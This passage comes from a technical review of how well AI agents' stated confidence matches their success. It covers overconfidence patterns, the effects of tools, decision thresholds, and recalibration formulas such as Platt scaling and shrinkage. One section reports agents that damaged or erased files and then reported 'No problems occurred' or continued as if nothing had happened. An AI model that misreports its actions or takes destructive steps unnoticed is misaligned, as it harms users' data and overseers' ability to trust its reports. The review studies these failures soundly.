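Imperfect knowledge of difficulty can produce this pattern without any general bias toward high confidence. Suppose an agent succeeds on a fraction m of its tasks and can only partly tell the hard ones from the easy ones. A sensible agent will then keep its estimates close to m. On tasks with a true chance p of success, its average confidence will be m + r(p − m), where r is 1 if it judges difficulty perfectly and 0 if it can't judge it at all. Subtracting p gives

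overconfidence gap = (1 − r)(m − p)

The gap is positive on hard tasks, negative on easy ones and zero on average, but such an agent can still be perfectly calibrated at every confidence level it uses. The earlier agent that stated 70% confidence on both test-writing and migrations is the case where r = 0.

By a rough calculation, this kind of noise could account for about three quarters of the overconfidence on LifeEval's hardest questions. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46, so r is about 0.56. With an average success rate of about 53%, the formula gives a gap of +19 points on the hardest questions and −17 on the easiest. The measured gaps were +25 and −12. Both are about 5 points higher than the formula gives, and this kind of noise can't produce a general excess.

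Models differ widely, which the average does not show. Michael and colleagues measured how much the overconfidence gap grows as difficulty rises. A slope of 1 means that confidence stays the same as tasks get harder, and a slope of 0 means that it falls by as much as difficulty rises.

| Models | Slope | Mean confidence | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 0.17 | 53.5% | 54.2% |
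| Six chat models | 0.73 | 66.5% | 52.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05. Reasoning models nearly eliminated the effect on questions where the difficulty is plain from the wording. In software tasks, though, the difficulty may lie in a file the agent hasn't opened yet. This may be why reasoning helped on LifeEval but not in Barkan and colleagues' coding experiment.

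Calibration on ordinary tests also varies by task, even for one model. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 four sets of questions. It was underconfident by 9 points at completing everyday descriptions, almost perfectly calibrated on school science and overconfident by 42 points on trivia. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was at least 98% on every set, while its accuracy ranged from 60% to 92%. These figures may be unreliable, because in the same experiment Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on the everyday descriptions, where random guessing among four options would get 25%. A scoring fault may have caused that result and affected the other models too.

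When records are short, sorting an agent's task types by success rate creates a hard-easy pattern even if the types are equally difficult. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence on every task and has exactly a 70% chance of success on each. With ten task types and 20 outcomes per type, the type with the worst results will show a 54% success rate on average, and the type with the best results 85%. The agent will look overconfident by 16 points on the "hard" type and underconfident by 15 on the "easy" one. LifeEval avoids this problem because its difficulty comes from life tables, not from the models' own results.

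The selection of test questions also affects measured overconfidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. According to Scale Labs' page on the test, human reviewers considered a proposed question only after several leading models had got it wrong. Selecting such questions makes models look overconfident, even if their confidence is sound on questions in general. This may explain part of the gap on any deliberately hard benchmark. It explains little of Gemini 3 Pro's 99% confidence, which would be sound in general only if the model succeeded on nearly every task outside the benchmark. But because of this selection effect, a 40-point gap on SWE-bench Pro is no reason to subtract 40 points from an agent's confidence on routine migrations.

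### Web search and code execution

The tools an agent uses may also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three configurations of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: without tools, with a tool and a prompt explaining it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning on its use. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They averaged each configuration's confidence in its wrong answers, using only questions that all three got wrong.

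| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool with a prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while code execution lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search engine almost always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like support for the answer. The act of searching may also raise the agent's confidence, whatever the search returns.

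The overconfidence gap also depends on accuracy, however, and search produced more right answers. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without a tool to 43.1% after training with search. If the model without a tool was about as confident on all questions as on the ones it got wrong, its gap was around 72 points. After training with search, its expected calibration error was 53 points, so the gap probably narrowed even though the model was more confident in its wrong answers. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives 67 points without search and 70 with it, almost no change. The extra confidence in wrong answers is still a problem for someone deciding whether to trust a single answer.

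The comparison covers one model with 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even with code execution, its confidence in wrong answers stayed near 90%. It is unclear whether the contrast holds for large agents that search, run code and edit files in one task.

To reduce overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward for both accuracy and calibration. Correct answers earned at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0. Higher confidence raised the reward for a correct answer and lowered it for a wrong one. The 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 53 to 30 points on Natural Questions, with no loss of accuracy, and from 61 to 19 points on a set of factual questions not used in training. But a similarly trained agent with a code tool still had an error of 57 points on the AIME 2024 math competition problems.

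Rewarding right and wrong answers differently was important. A simpler reward gave 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence, so right and wrong answers given with 0% confidence earned the same. Under this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model got better at giving its wrong answers low confidence, and its calibration error fell to 9 points, but its accuracy fell by half, to 22%.

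### Proposed causes

The first proposed cause is that training favours confident answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to score well with it. If people prefer confident answers, this training will encourage confidence whether or not the answers are right. Michael and colleagues suggest this, citing earlier work, and Ghosh and Panday suggest something similar for Kimi K2. Both tested finished models, so neither could compare confidence before and after the training. This can't be the only influence, because it would also raise confidence on easy questions, and most of the models in LifeEval were underconfident on those.

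Grading may also reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues showing that such rewards can harm calibration. This incentive explains why a model would answer when it should abstain, but it doesn't by itself explain high stated confidence, which has no effect on the reward. The results from Xuan and colleagues are also mixed, since training to use a tool raised confidence in wrong answers for search but lowered it for code. Adding confidence to the reward reduced the calibration error, but that doesn't show that the original reward caused it.

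A third possibility is that an agent anchors on its own plausible solution. Kaddour and colleagues propose this to explain why agents ranked tasks less well after seeing the finished change, and their main example is the dark-mode task described earlier. Better evidence comes from question answering. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 for their confidence first, then for the answer in a separate prompt. This significantly reduced overconfidence and made confidence more sensitive to difficulty.

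For the coding agents, though, anchoring explains little of the overall gap. Mean confidence was already 64% to 99% before any solution existed, and for two of the three models it was lower afterwards. A preference for their own work doesn't seem to be responsible either. On 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge each other's changes as well as their own. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own changes 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. Both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's changes higher, and it was also the better programmer in the main experiment.

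Patchy knowledge may also cause overconfidence. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares models whose abilities are limited in different ways, for example by damaged memory or shortened reasoning. Partial or outdated memory led to much more overconfidence than complete ignorance. This would matter for a coding agent that remembers an old version of a software library, because it would write calls that look right but no longer work. In the same experiments, models were less overconfident when they reasoned from supplied evidence, which seems to conflict with the effect of search on Qwen2.5-3B. The quality of the evidence may explain the difference, since a search engine can return irrelevant passages.

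Of these explanations, the weak link between confidence and difficulty has the most direct support, because LifeEval varied difficulty while holding the rest of the question fixed. It explains differences between task types better than it explains overconfidence in general, the causes of which remain uncertain and may differ between models.

### Models of late 2026

Humanity's Last Exam offers the longest comparison across generations. It reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and so gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. When the test first appeared, in early 2025, models typically answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. An encyclopedia article on the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists results from February 2026:

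| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |

By autumn 2026, the most accurate model on the Scale Labs leaderboard answered 54.8% correctly, with a calibration error of 39 points.

Much of this improvement could have happened without any change in confidence. If a model's stated confidence is 95% on every question, its calibration error is 87 points when it gets 8% right and 40 points when it gets 55% right. But some models do give lower confidence. The second and third most accurate models on the leaderboard had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points, so calibration evidently doesn't come automatically with ability. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the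 root-mean-square calibration error, so the better calibrated model's average confidence was at most about 67%.

Errors in the answer key could inflate all these figures. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the correct answer is marked wrong and looks overconfident. The test's makers have since released revised versions.

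Agents' success rates have risen even faster. On a revised version of SWE-bench Pro, Scale Labs reports scores of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5, 99.2% for Gemini 4 Argon and 99.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. An agent with one of these scores that still stated 73% confidence after finishing such tasks, as GPT-5.2-Codex did, would be underconfident by about 26 points. These leaderboards record success but not stated confidence, so they can't show whether confidence has risen as much.

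Success still depends a lot on the type of task. Fable 5.1 scored 67% on writing tests for software, 57% on restructuring code and 18% on a collection of paid remote-work projects.

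## What does overconfidence cost when an agent acts on it?

Overconfidence does damage when it changes a decision. Suppose a successful task is worth V, a failed one costs L, and leaving the task alone is worth 0. If the true chance of success is p, attempting the task is worth

pV − (1 − p)L

on average. This is positive when

p > L/(L + V)

so an agent should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above that threshold. If a failure costs as much as a success gains, the threshold is 50%. If it costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%.

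### The rule applied to two types of task

The agent in the running example states 70% confidence on every task, but it succeeds on 90% of its test-writing tasks and 50% of its database migrations. Each success is worth 1 in this example.

| Cost of a failure | Threshold | Decision at 70% confidence | Value of attempting a test-writing task | Value of attempting a migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
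| 1.5 | 60% | Attempt both types | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 80% | Decline both types | +0.50 | −1.50 |

When the penalty for a failure is 1.5, the agent expects to gain 0.25 from each migration but loses 0.25 on average. When the penalty is 4, it turns down test-writing tasks that would gain it an average of 0.50 each. If its confidence were corrected for each task type, it would attempt only the test-writing tasks in both cases. Over 100 tasks of each type, its total would rise from 50 to 75 in the first case and from 0 to 50 in the second.

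The harm from a 20-point calibration error depends on what is at stake. A wrong estimate is harmless if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. If a failed migration meant a loss of 10, the threshold would be 91%, and the agent would rightly decline migrations despite being overconfident by 20 points. The overconfidence matters only when the threshold is between 50% and 70%, which corresponds to a loss from failure of between 1 and about 2.3. When the decision is wrong, the average loss is (V + L) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. For the migrations in the first row, that is 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.25.

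### Small errors over many steps

A run of 20 independent steps that must all succeed has an 82% chance of success if each step has a 99% chance, but only a 36% chance if each step has a 95% chance. An agent that estimates 99% per step when the true chance is 95% overestimates its chance of success by 4 percentage points on each step and by 46 on the whole run.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues use the same product to explain how an early mistake can ruin a long run. They add that the steps are not independent, because once a mistake enters the agent's context, the agent treats it as fact and builds on it in later steps.

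The product also applies only if every mistake is fatal, but an agent that runs its tests can often notice and repair a mistake. If an agent's steps are 95% reliable and it repairs half of its mistakes, only 2.5% of its steps cause lasting harm, and it completes 60% of its 20-step runs instead of 36%.

### Choices between attempting and declining

An agent can use its confidence to decide whether to start a task and, after that, whether to proceed, check its work, ask the user a question, hand the task to a person or a stronger model, or stop a run that is going badly. When deciding whether to stop, it should weigh only the future benefits and drawbacks of continuing, since stopping can't recover the effort already spent.

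Each choice has its own threshold. Suppose V is still 1, and a review reduces a task's value by 0.2 but catches every failure before it does harm. A reviewed task is then worth p − 0.2. If the harm from an unreviewed failure is 4, reviewing beats both proceeding alone and declining whenever p is between 20% and 95%. A migration is now worth 0.30 instead of −1.50, and a test-writing task 0.70 instead of 0.50. The agent's 70% estimate leads to the right choice on both types, although it is off by 20 points on each. Calibration therefore matters less when checks are reliable and take little away from a task's value. The dangerous error is mistaken confidence above 95%, which would lead the agent to skip the review.

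A probability alone doesn't always determine the best choice. An agent might give a database migration a 50% chance of success because the user hasn't said which database to move, or because the move is technically difficult. Asking the user would help in the first case, and handing the task over would help in the second. So it is useful for an agent to explain its doubt as well as give a number.

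### Risk and coverage

A *risk-coverage curve* plots the failure rate among attempted tasks against the share of tasks attempted, starting with the highest-confidence tasks. The earlier record of 20 migrations gives three points on this curve. The last column uses a gain of 1 for each success and a loss of 1.5 for each failure.

| Migrations attempted | Coverage | Failure rate | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
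| Those at 90% | 25% | 0% | +5 |
| Those at 90% and 70% | 75% | 40% | 0 |
| All | 100% | 50% | −5 |

The shape of the curve depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's stated confidence separates the migrations that succeed from those that fail. If the agent had stated 50% on every migration, the expected failure rate would be 50% at any coverage. Recalibration that preserves the order of the tasks leaves the curve unchanged but changes where on it the agent stops. With a threshold of 60%, the agent attempts 15 migrations based on its original estimates, for a total of zero, and five based on the corrected estimates (100%, 40% and 20%), for a total of 5.

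Correcting confidence by task type can lower the failure rate at a given coverage, the share of tasks the agent acts on. When the agent states 70% on all 200 tasks in the two-type example, it can't tell which are safer, so its expected failure rate is 30% at any coverage. After the correction, it ranks the test-writing tasks first, and at 50% coverage only 10% of the tasks it acts on fail.

### Do models act on their stated confidence?

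The threshold rule helps only if something applies it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply it themselves. Models could answer or abstain on three sets of questions. They earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and lost a stated penalty for a wrong answer. The penalties went up to 100, at which point the threshold is 99%. The models almost never abstained, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

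Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule outside the model, using the confidence that each model had stated. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the size of the penalty:

| Model | Mean confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
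| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |

The rule improved all ten models' scores, but every score remained below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. If the models' confidence were calibrated, following the rule would not lose points on average. The remaining losses therefore come from overconfidence, since the models were more than 90% confident in too many wrong answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, overconfidence accounts for more than half of the original loss.

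Other experiments show that models can act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. They also changed the internal activity associated with confidence in one model, Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less when they raised that activity and more when they lowered it. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, so they left it out of the analysis.

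Differences in the instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry, and in a later test gave them an explicit confidence threshold. Wang and colleagues gave their models only a penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. But the two groups also used different models and questions, and neither tested this explanation directly.

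Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of paid coding jobs, with a prompt urging them to decline any job they weren't confident of completing. The models' choices to accept or decline closely followed a threshold on their stated confidence. All the models were risk-averse, requiring better odds than the payoffs alone justified, but they still made poor decisions because they overestimated their chances of success.

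Risk aversion can offset overconfidence, but only crudely. If the agent in the running example required 80% confidence where 60% was enough, it would avoid the unprofitable migrations but also turn down the profitable test-writing.

An agent with accurate beliefs can still make bad decisions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models in strategic games often fail to choose the best action given their accurate beliefs, even after stating those beliefs. When the stakes are known, it is safer to calculate outside the model how confident the agent must be to act, then compare that threshold with its corrected confidence. Better self-knowledge would also make an agent more effective when it is used for harm, because it could avoid attempts that are likely to fail.

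### Doubt as a trigger for reflection

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, from January 2026, uses stated confidence to decide when an agent should reconsider an action. At every step, the agent proposes an action, gives its confidence and explains any doubts. It acts if its confidence meets a threshold, which is 85% by default. Otherwise, the system generates three revised proposals that must address the stated doubts, and favours an action that recurs among them with high confidence. The agent's confidence and doubts stay in its context for later steps.

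Zhang, Choubey and colleagues compared this method with several others on 140 household tasks in ALFWorld and 140 shopping tasks in WebShop.

| Method | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote among six proposals | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reflection only when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
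| The same, with past doubts kept in context | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflecting selectively did better than reflecting at every step. Constant reflection can lead an agent to change actions that were already right. Some of the gain probably comes from generating several proposals, since a simple vote among them achieved more than half of the gain. The full method beat the vote by only seven or eight tasks on each benchmark, so that advantage is uncertain.

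The paper reports that the method corrected 14.3% of the basic agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. These figures match the 10.7-point gain in ALFWorld only if they are percentages of all 140 tasks, which would mean the method fixed 20 tasks and spoiled 5. If reflection had no effect, a split that uneven would occur about once in 250 experiments.

Reflection sometimes made overconfidence worse. Confidence often rose more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, partly because the successful runs started with higher confidence. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also describe agents whose own reasoning led them to accept a mistaken plan.

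The method can't help when an agent is confidently wrong. If the agent reports 95% confidence in a step that has a 60% chance of working, the step never triggers reflection. Raising the confidence threshold catches more of these steps but also wastes effort on easy ones. Raising it from 90% to 95% greatly increased the number of model calls but improved the success rate only a little.

### High confidence at the moment of action

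If an agent may act alone whenever its confidence is high, its calibration matters most when its confidence is high. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested this with a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which of the opponent's pieces was royal. The game software kept a hidden log of which pieces were royal.

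The results below cover captures where the model had put the chance that the captured piece was royal at 50% or more.

| Model | Correct | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 2% | 0–9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, higher token limit | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22–79% |

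A calibrated model would have been right in at least half of these cases on average. Flash-Lite clearly fell far short of that, and it did almost as badly in a second batch of games. There is much less evidence on the other models, and the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is consistent with good calibration.

The task was also extremely hard. Joshi found no method, including a hand-built tracker, that reliably beat guessing evenly among the pieces once the answer could no longer be worked out from the rules. The models mistakenly stated high confidence when they had almost no useful information. The way cases were selected probably lowered the success rates too, because a piece left open to capture is less likely to be the one the opponent most wants to protect.

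The experiment also does not show that false beliefs caused the captures. When Flash-Lite had named at least two candidates, 74% of its captures were of pieces it had not named. In one game, it gave 70% and 20% to two squares and nothing to a third, then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was royal, so the model won. A record of outcomes would list this game as a success without showing the false belief.

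### Irreversible damage and excessive caution

In real work, an agent may not notice that it has caused damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Unlike an apology written later, that statement shows what the agent reported at the time, but it doesn't show how confident the agent was before it acted.

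In the reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In those that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases involved permanent loss. People mostly publish such reports when something goes wrong, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cause damage. They do suggest that the harm from a failure can vary enormously within one task type. A failed migration might waste an hour if there is a tested backup but destroy the data if there isn't, so the two cases need different thresholds for acting even when the chance of success is the same.

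Asking for approval before every action is not a good solution. Zhong and colleagues note that frequent requests stall the agent and tire its users, who often start approving everything without looking. In the earlier example, where a review subtracts 0.2 from the payoff and a failure subtracts 4, the reviewer must catch 85% of failed migrations for the work to break even. A tired reviewer who catches half of them would turn an average gain of 0.30 into a loss of 0.70.

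An agent needs less confidence to act when its actions are reversible, because failure does less damage. If an undo function reduces the loss from a failure from 4 to 0.25, the threshold falls from 80% to 20%, and even the migrations with a 50% chance of success are worth attempting. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent inspect and reverse each one. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agents left the changes in place because they looked consistent with the goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents still succeeded 99% of the time, with fewer interruptions for the user.

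## How do past outcomes correct the confidence for one task type?

Recalibration corrects an agent's stated confidence using a formula fitted to past outcomes. The simplest useful formula has one adjustable number. More flexible formulas can correct more kinds of error, but they need more outcomes than most task types have.

### A shift in log-odds

The obvious correction is to subtract the overconfidence gap, but this fails near the ends of the scale. If an agent is overconfident by 20 points on database migrations and states 10% on one of them, subtraction gives −10%. Working in log-odds avoids the problem. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

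logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, with no limit in either direction. The correction adds a constant b:

logit(corrected) = logit(stated) + b

Suppose the agent states 70% on every migration and half of them succeed. The log-odds are 0.85 at 70% and 0 at 50%, so the shift b is −0.85. If the agent states 90% on its next migration, the shift lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.35, or 79%. This is the same as multiplying the odds by 3/7, which takes them from 9 to 1 down to about 3.9 to 1. The same shift lowers a stated 50% to 30%.

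The 79% is an extrapolation, because this record contains no migrations where the agent stated 90%. It assumes that the agent inflates its odds by the same factor at every confidence level. But the agent might state 90% only when it has good reason to, in which case 90% could be right. Or its stated confidence might be unrelated to whether a migration succeeds, in which case 90% should also become 50%. Settling this requires a fair number of outcomes at other confidence levels. In the earlier record of 20 migrations with varying confidence, all five at 90% succeeded, but that would happen 32% of the time even if their true success rate were 79%.

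No shift can lower a stated confidence of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite, so one has to cap the stated number first. The choice of cap affects the result, since a shift of −0.85 lowers 99% to 98% but leaves 99.99% almost unchanged. A shift of this size is too small to correct an agent that often states 99% or 100% and often fails.

### More flexible formulas

*Platt scaling* adds a slope, a, to the shift:

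logit(corrected) = a × logit(stated) + b

One chooses the slope a and shift b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A slope below 1 pulls the agent's numbers closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. Some software applies the same curve to the stated probability instead of its log-odds, but *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) calls the log-odds the more natural input. With log-odds, a slope of 1 and a shift of 0 leave a calibrated agent's numbers unchanged, whereas no slope and shift can do this when the input is the probability itself.

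*Temperature scaling* keeps the slope and drops the shift. It divides the log-odds by a number T, the temperature. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found it surprisingly effective for image and text classifiers, which choose among several options. It has a serious flaw for a single probability of success, because it always leaves 50% unchanged and cannot move a number from above 50% to below it. If an agent states 77% and succeeds 22% of the time, temperature scaling cannot lower its confidence to 22%.

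*Histogram binning* sorts past tasks into bins by stated confidence and replaces each stated confidence with the success rate in its bin. Foster and Hart's correction is the version with one bin for each confidence level the agent uses. Binning requires no assumption about how the error varies with confidence, but each bin's success rate has to be estimated from the outcomes in that bin alone.

*Isotonic regression* also replaces confidence with observed success rates, but it sets the bins from the data and never gives a higher stated confidence a lower corrected value. If success rates fall as confidence rises, it merges neighbouring bins until they no longer do. For example, if 2 of 5 tasks succeeded at 50% confidence and 1 of 10 at 70%, both levels would be corrected to 3 in 15, or 20%.

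The methods give quite different answers for the record of 20 migrations:

| Method | Stated 50% (1 of 5 succeeded) | Stated 70% (4 of 10) | Stated 90% (5 of 5) | Mean corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift (b = −0.96) | 28% | 47% | 78% | 50% |
| Platt scaling (a = 2.24, b = −2.02) | 12% | 47% | 95% | 50% |
| Temperature scaling (T = 1.48) | 50% | 64% | 82% | 65% |
| Histogram binning or isotonic regression | 20% | 40% | 100% | 50% |

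The shift is slightly larger than −0.85 because the same change in log-odds moves a confidence of 90% by fewer percentage points than it moves one of 70%. Temperature scaling leaves the agent overconfident by 15 points. Histogram binning and isotonic regression give the same result here because the success rates were already in order of confidence. Based on five outcomes, both assign a 100% chance of success to the next migration that the agent rates at 90%.

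Platt scaling suggests that the agent's confidence estimates should be further apart, but the evidence is weak. The slope of 2.24 has a standard error of about 1.1, so 20 migrations are too few to rule out a slope of 1, which would reduce Platt scaling to the simple shift. Ten times as many outcomes would reduce the standard error to about 0.35.

### How many outcomes does each formula need?

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared the methods on Laya, a small model that reads a text and picks one of several listed options, such as categories for a support ticket. They sorted 1,065 questions into four types by the kind of question and the number of options, then measured ECE within each type and averaged the results. Without correction, the average was 14.3 points.

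| Method, fitted separately to each type | ECE on the outcomes used for fitting | ECE on other outcomes | Outcomes needed per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.4 points | 7.8 points | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 3.5 points | 4.6 points | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 0 | 7.6 points | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 7.4 points | 80 |

The third column comes from *cross-fitting*. Khan and Misri divided the questions into five parts, fitted each formula to four of them and scored it on the fifth, rotating until every question had been scored once. They repeated this with ten different divisions. The last column gives the number of outcomes at which a method removed at least 35% of the original error.

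Histogram binning and isotonic regression had no error on the outcomes used to fit them, but this is true by construction and doesn't show how well they would work on the next task. Cross-fitting also somewhat understates the error, because it tests a formula on questions from the same sources as the ones used to fit it. When Khan and Misri held out each of their seven question sets in turn, temperature scaling reduced the error only to 9.9 points. A language model also wrote and labelled all the questions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to agents.

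Temperature scaling looks better here than it would for an agent that states only its probability of success. Laya gives a probability for each option, and with several options a higher temperature can lower the top probability below 50%. Raising the temperature can't move an agent's single probability from above 50% to below it.

Each type needed its own correction because Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.3 to 17.3 points.

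When an agent uses confidence only to decide whether to act, separate thresholds for each task type can work nearly as well as recalibration. Khan and Misri aimed for a 10% error rate among the questions Laya was allowed to answer. With one threshold for all types, it could answer 6.9% of the questions before recalibration and 46.3% afterwards. With a separate threshold for each type and no recalibration, it could answer 45.4%. Recalibration is still more useful when the stakes vary from task to task, because the same corrected probability can be used with any threshold.

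Other comparisons broadly agree that the best method depends on the amount of data. The *Probability calibration* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, recommends Platt scaling for small samples and says that isotonic regression does as well or better with more than about 1,000 samples, a figure based on Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's comparison of the two methods in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). In nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, Berta and colleagues found that smooth curves beat methods based on bins. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which covers mathematical questions, found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most because it can follow bends that a smooth curve misses, though it needs a record long enough to show where they are.

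Even Platt scaling can fail on a short record. If every success had higher confidence than every failure, a steeper curve always fits better, so the slope grows without limit. In one of Khan and Misri's runs, it reached 79,820, and the average error rose from 7.8 to 13.9 points. They prevented this by limiting how far the slope could move at each fitting step, and also penalized departures from a slope of 1 and a shift of 0. For an agent with a few dozen migrations on record, the data can usually support only the simple shift.

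### Shrinkage for short records

With only four outcomes, even a single success rate is unreliable. If one of four migrations succeeds, the observed rate is 25%, but the true rate is probably higher if the agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks overall. Shrinkage combines the two rates into one estimate.

The usual derivation starts with a *beta distribution*, which describes what one believes about the success rate p before seeing any outcomes on this task type:

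prior density ∝ p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

Its mean is α/(α + β). The probability of s successes and n − s failures is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which simply adds the exponents, so the result is another beta distribution with α + s in place of α and β + n − s in place of β. Its mean is

estimate = (α + s)/(α + β + n)

The prior therefore acts like α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. A prior equivalent to 10 outcomes with a 70% success rate has α = 7 and β = 3.

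| Migrations on record | Observed rate | Calculation | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 4 | 25% | (7 + 1)/(10 + 4) | 57% |
| 10 successes in 20 | 50% | (7 + 10)/(10 + 20) | 57% |
| 50 successes in 100 | 50% | (7 + 50)/(10 + 100) | 52% |

The first two estimates agree because a very poor result on four tasks shifts the estimate about as much as a mediocre one on 20. The estimate from 20 outcomes is more certain, with a standard deviation of 9 points rather than 13. The shrunk estimate can also replace the observed rate in calculating the log-odds shift. If the agent stated 70% on all four migrations, using the raw rate of 25% would correct a stated 90% to 56%, while using the shrunk estimate of 57% would correct it to 84%.

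The right strength for the prior depends on how much true success rates differ between task types. A prior with mean μ that is worth m outcomes implies that these rates have variance μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1). For example, a prior worth 10 outcomes with a mean of 70% implies a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between types. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the prior should be worth about 83 outcomes. Subtracting the variance expected by chance from the variance of the observed rates across types gives an estimate of the true variance.

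Shrinkage also corrects for bad luck in the task types with the lowest observed success rates. An observed rate combines the true rate with luck, so the lowest rates tend to come from types that had bad luck. In the earlier example of ten equally difficult task types, the lowest observed rate averaged 54%, although the true rate was 70%. A correction based on the 54% figure would make the agent underconfident by 16 percentage points on its next tasks of that type.

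With a prior worth 10 outcomes, a type with an observed rate of 50% after 20 outcomes has an expected true rate of 57%, so about a third of its 20-point shortfall below 70% is bad luck. After only four outcomes, luck would account for about 70% of the shortfall. If the prior is right, the estimate holds however the type was chosen, because it already accounts for all the type's outcomes. In the example where all ten types are identical, the estimated spread between types would usually be close to zero, so the prior would be very strong and would pull every type back to about 70%.

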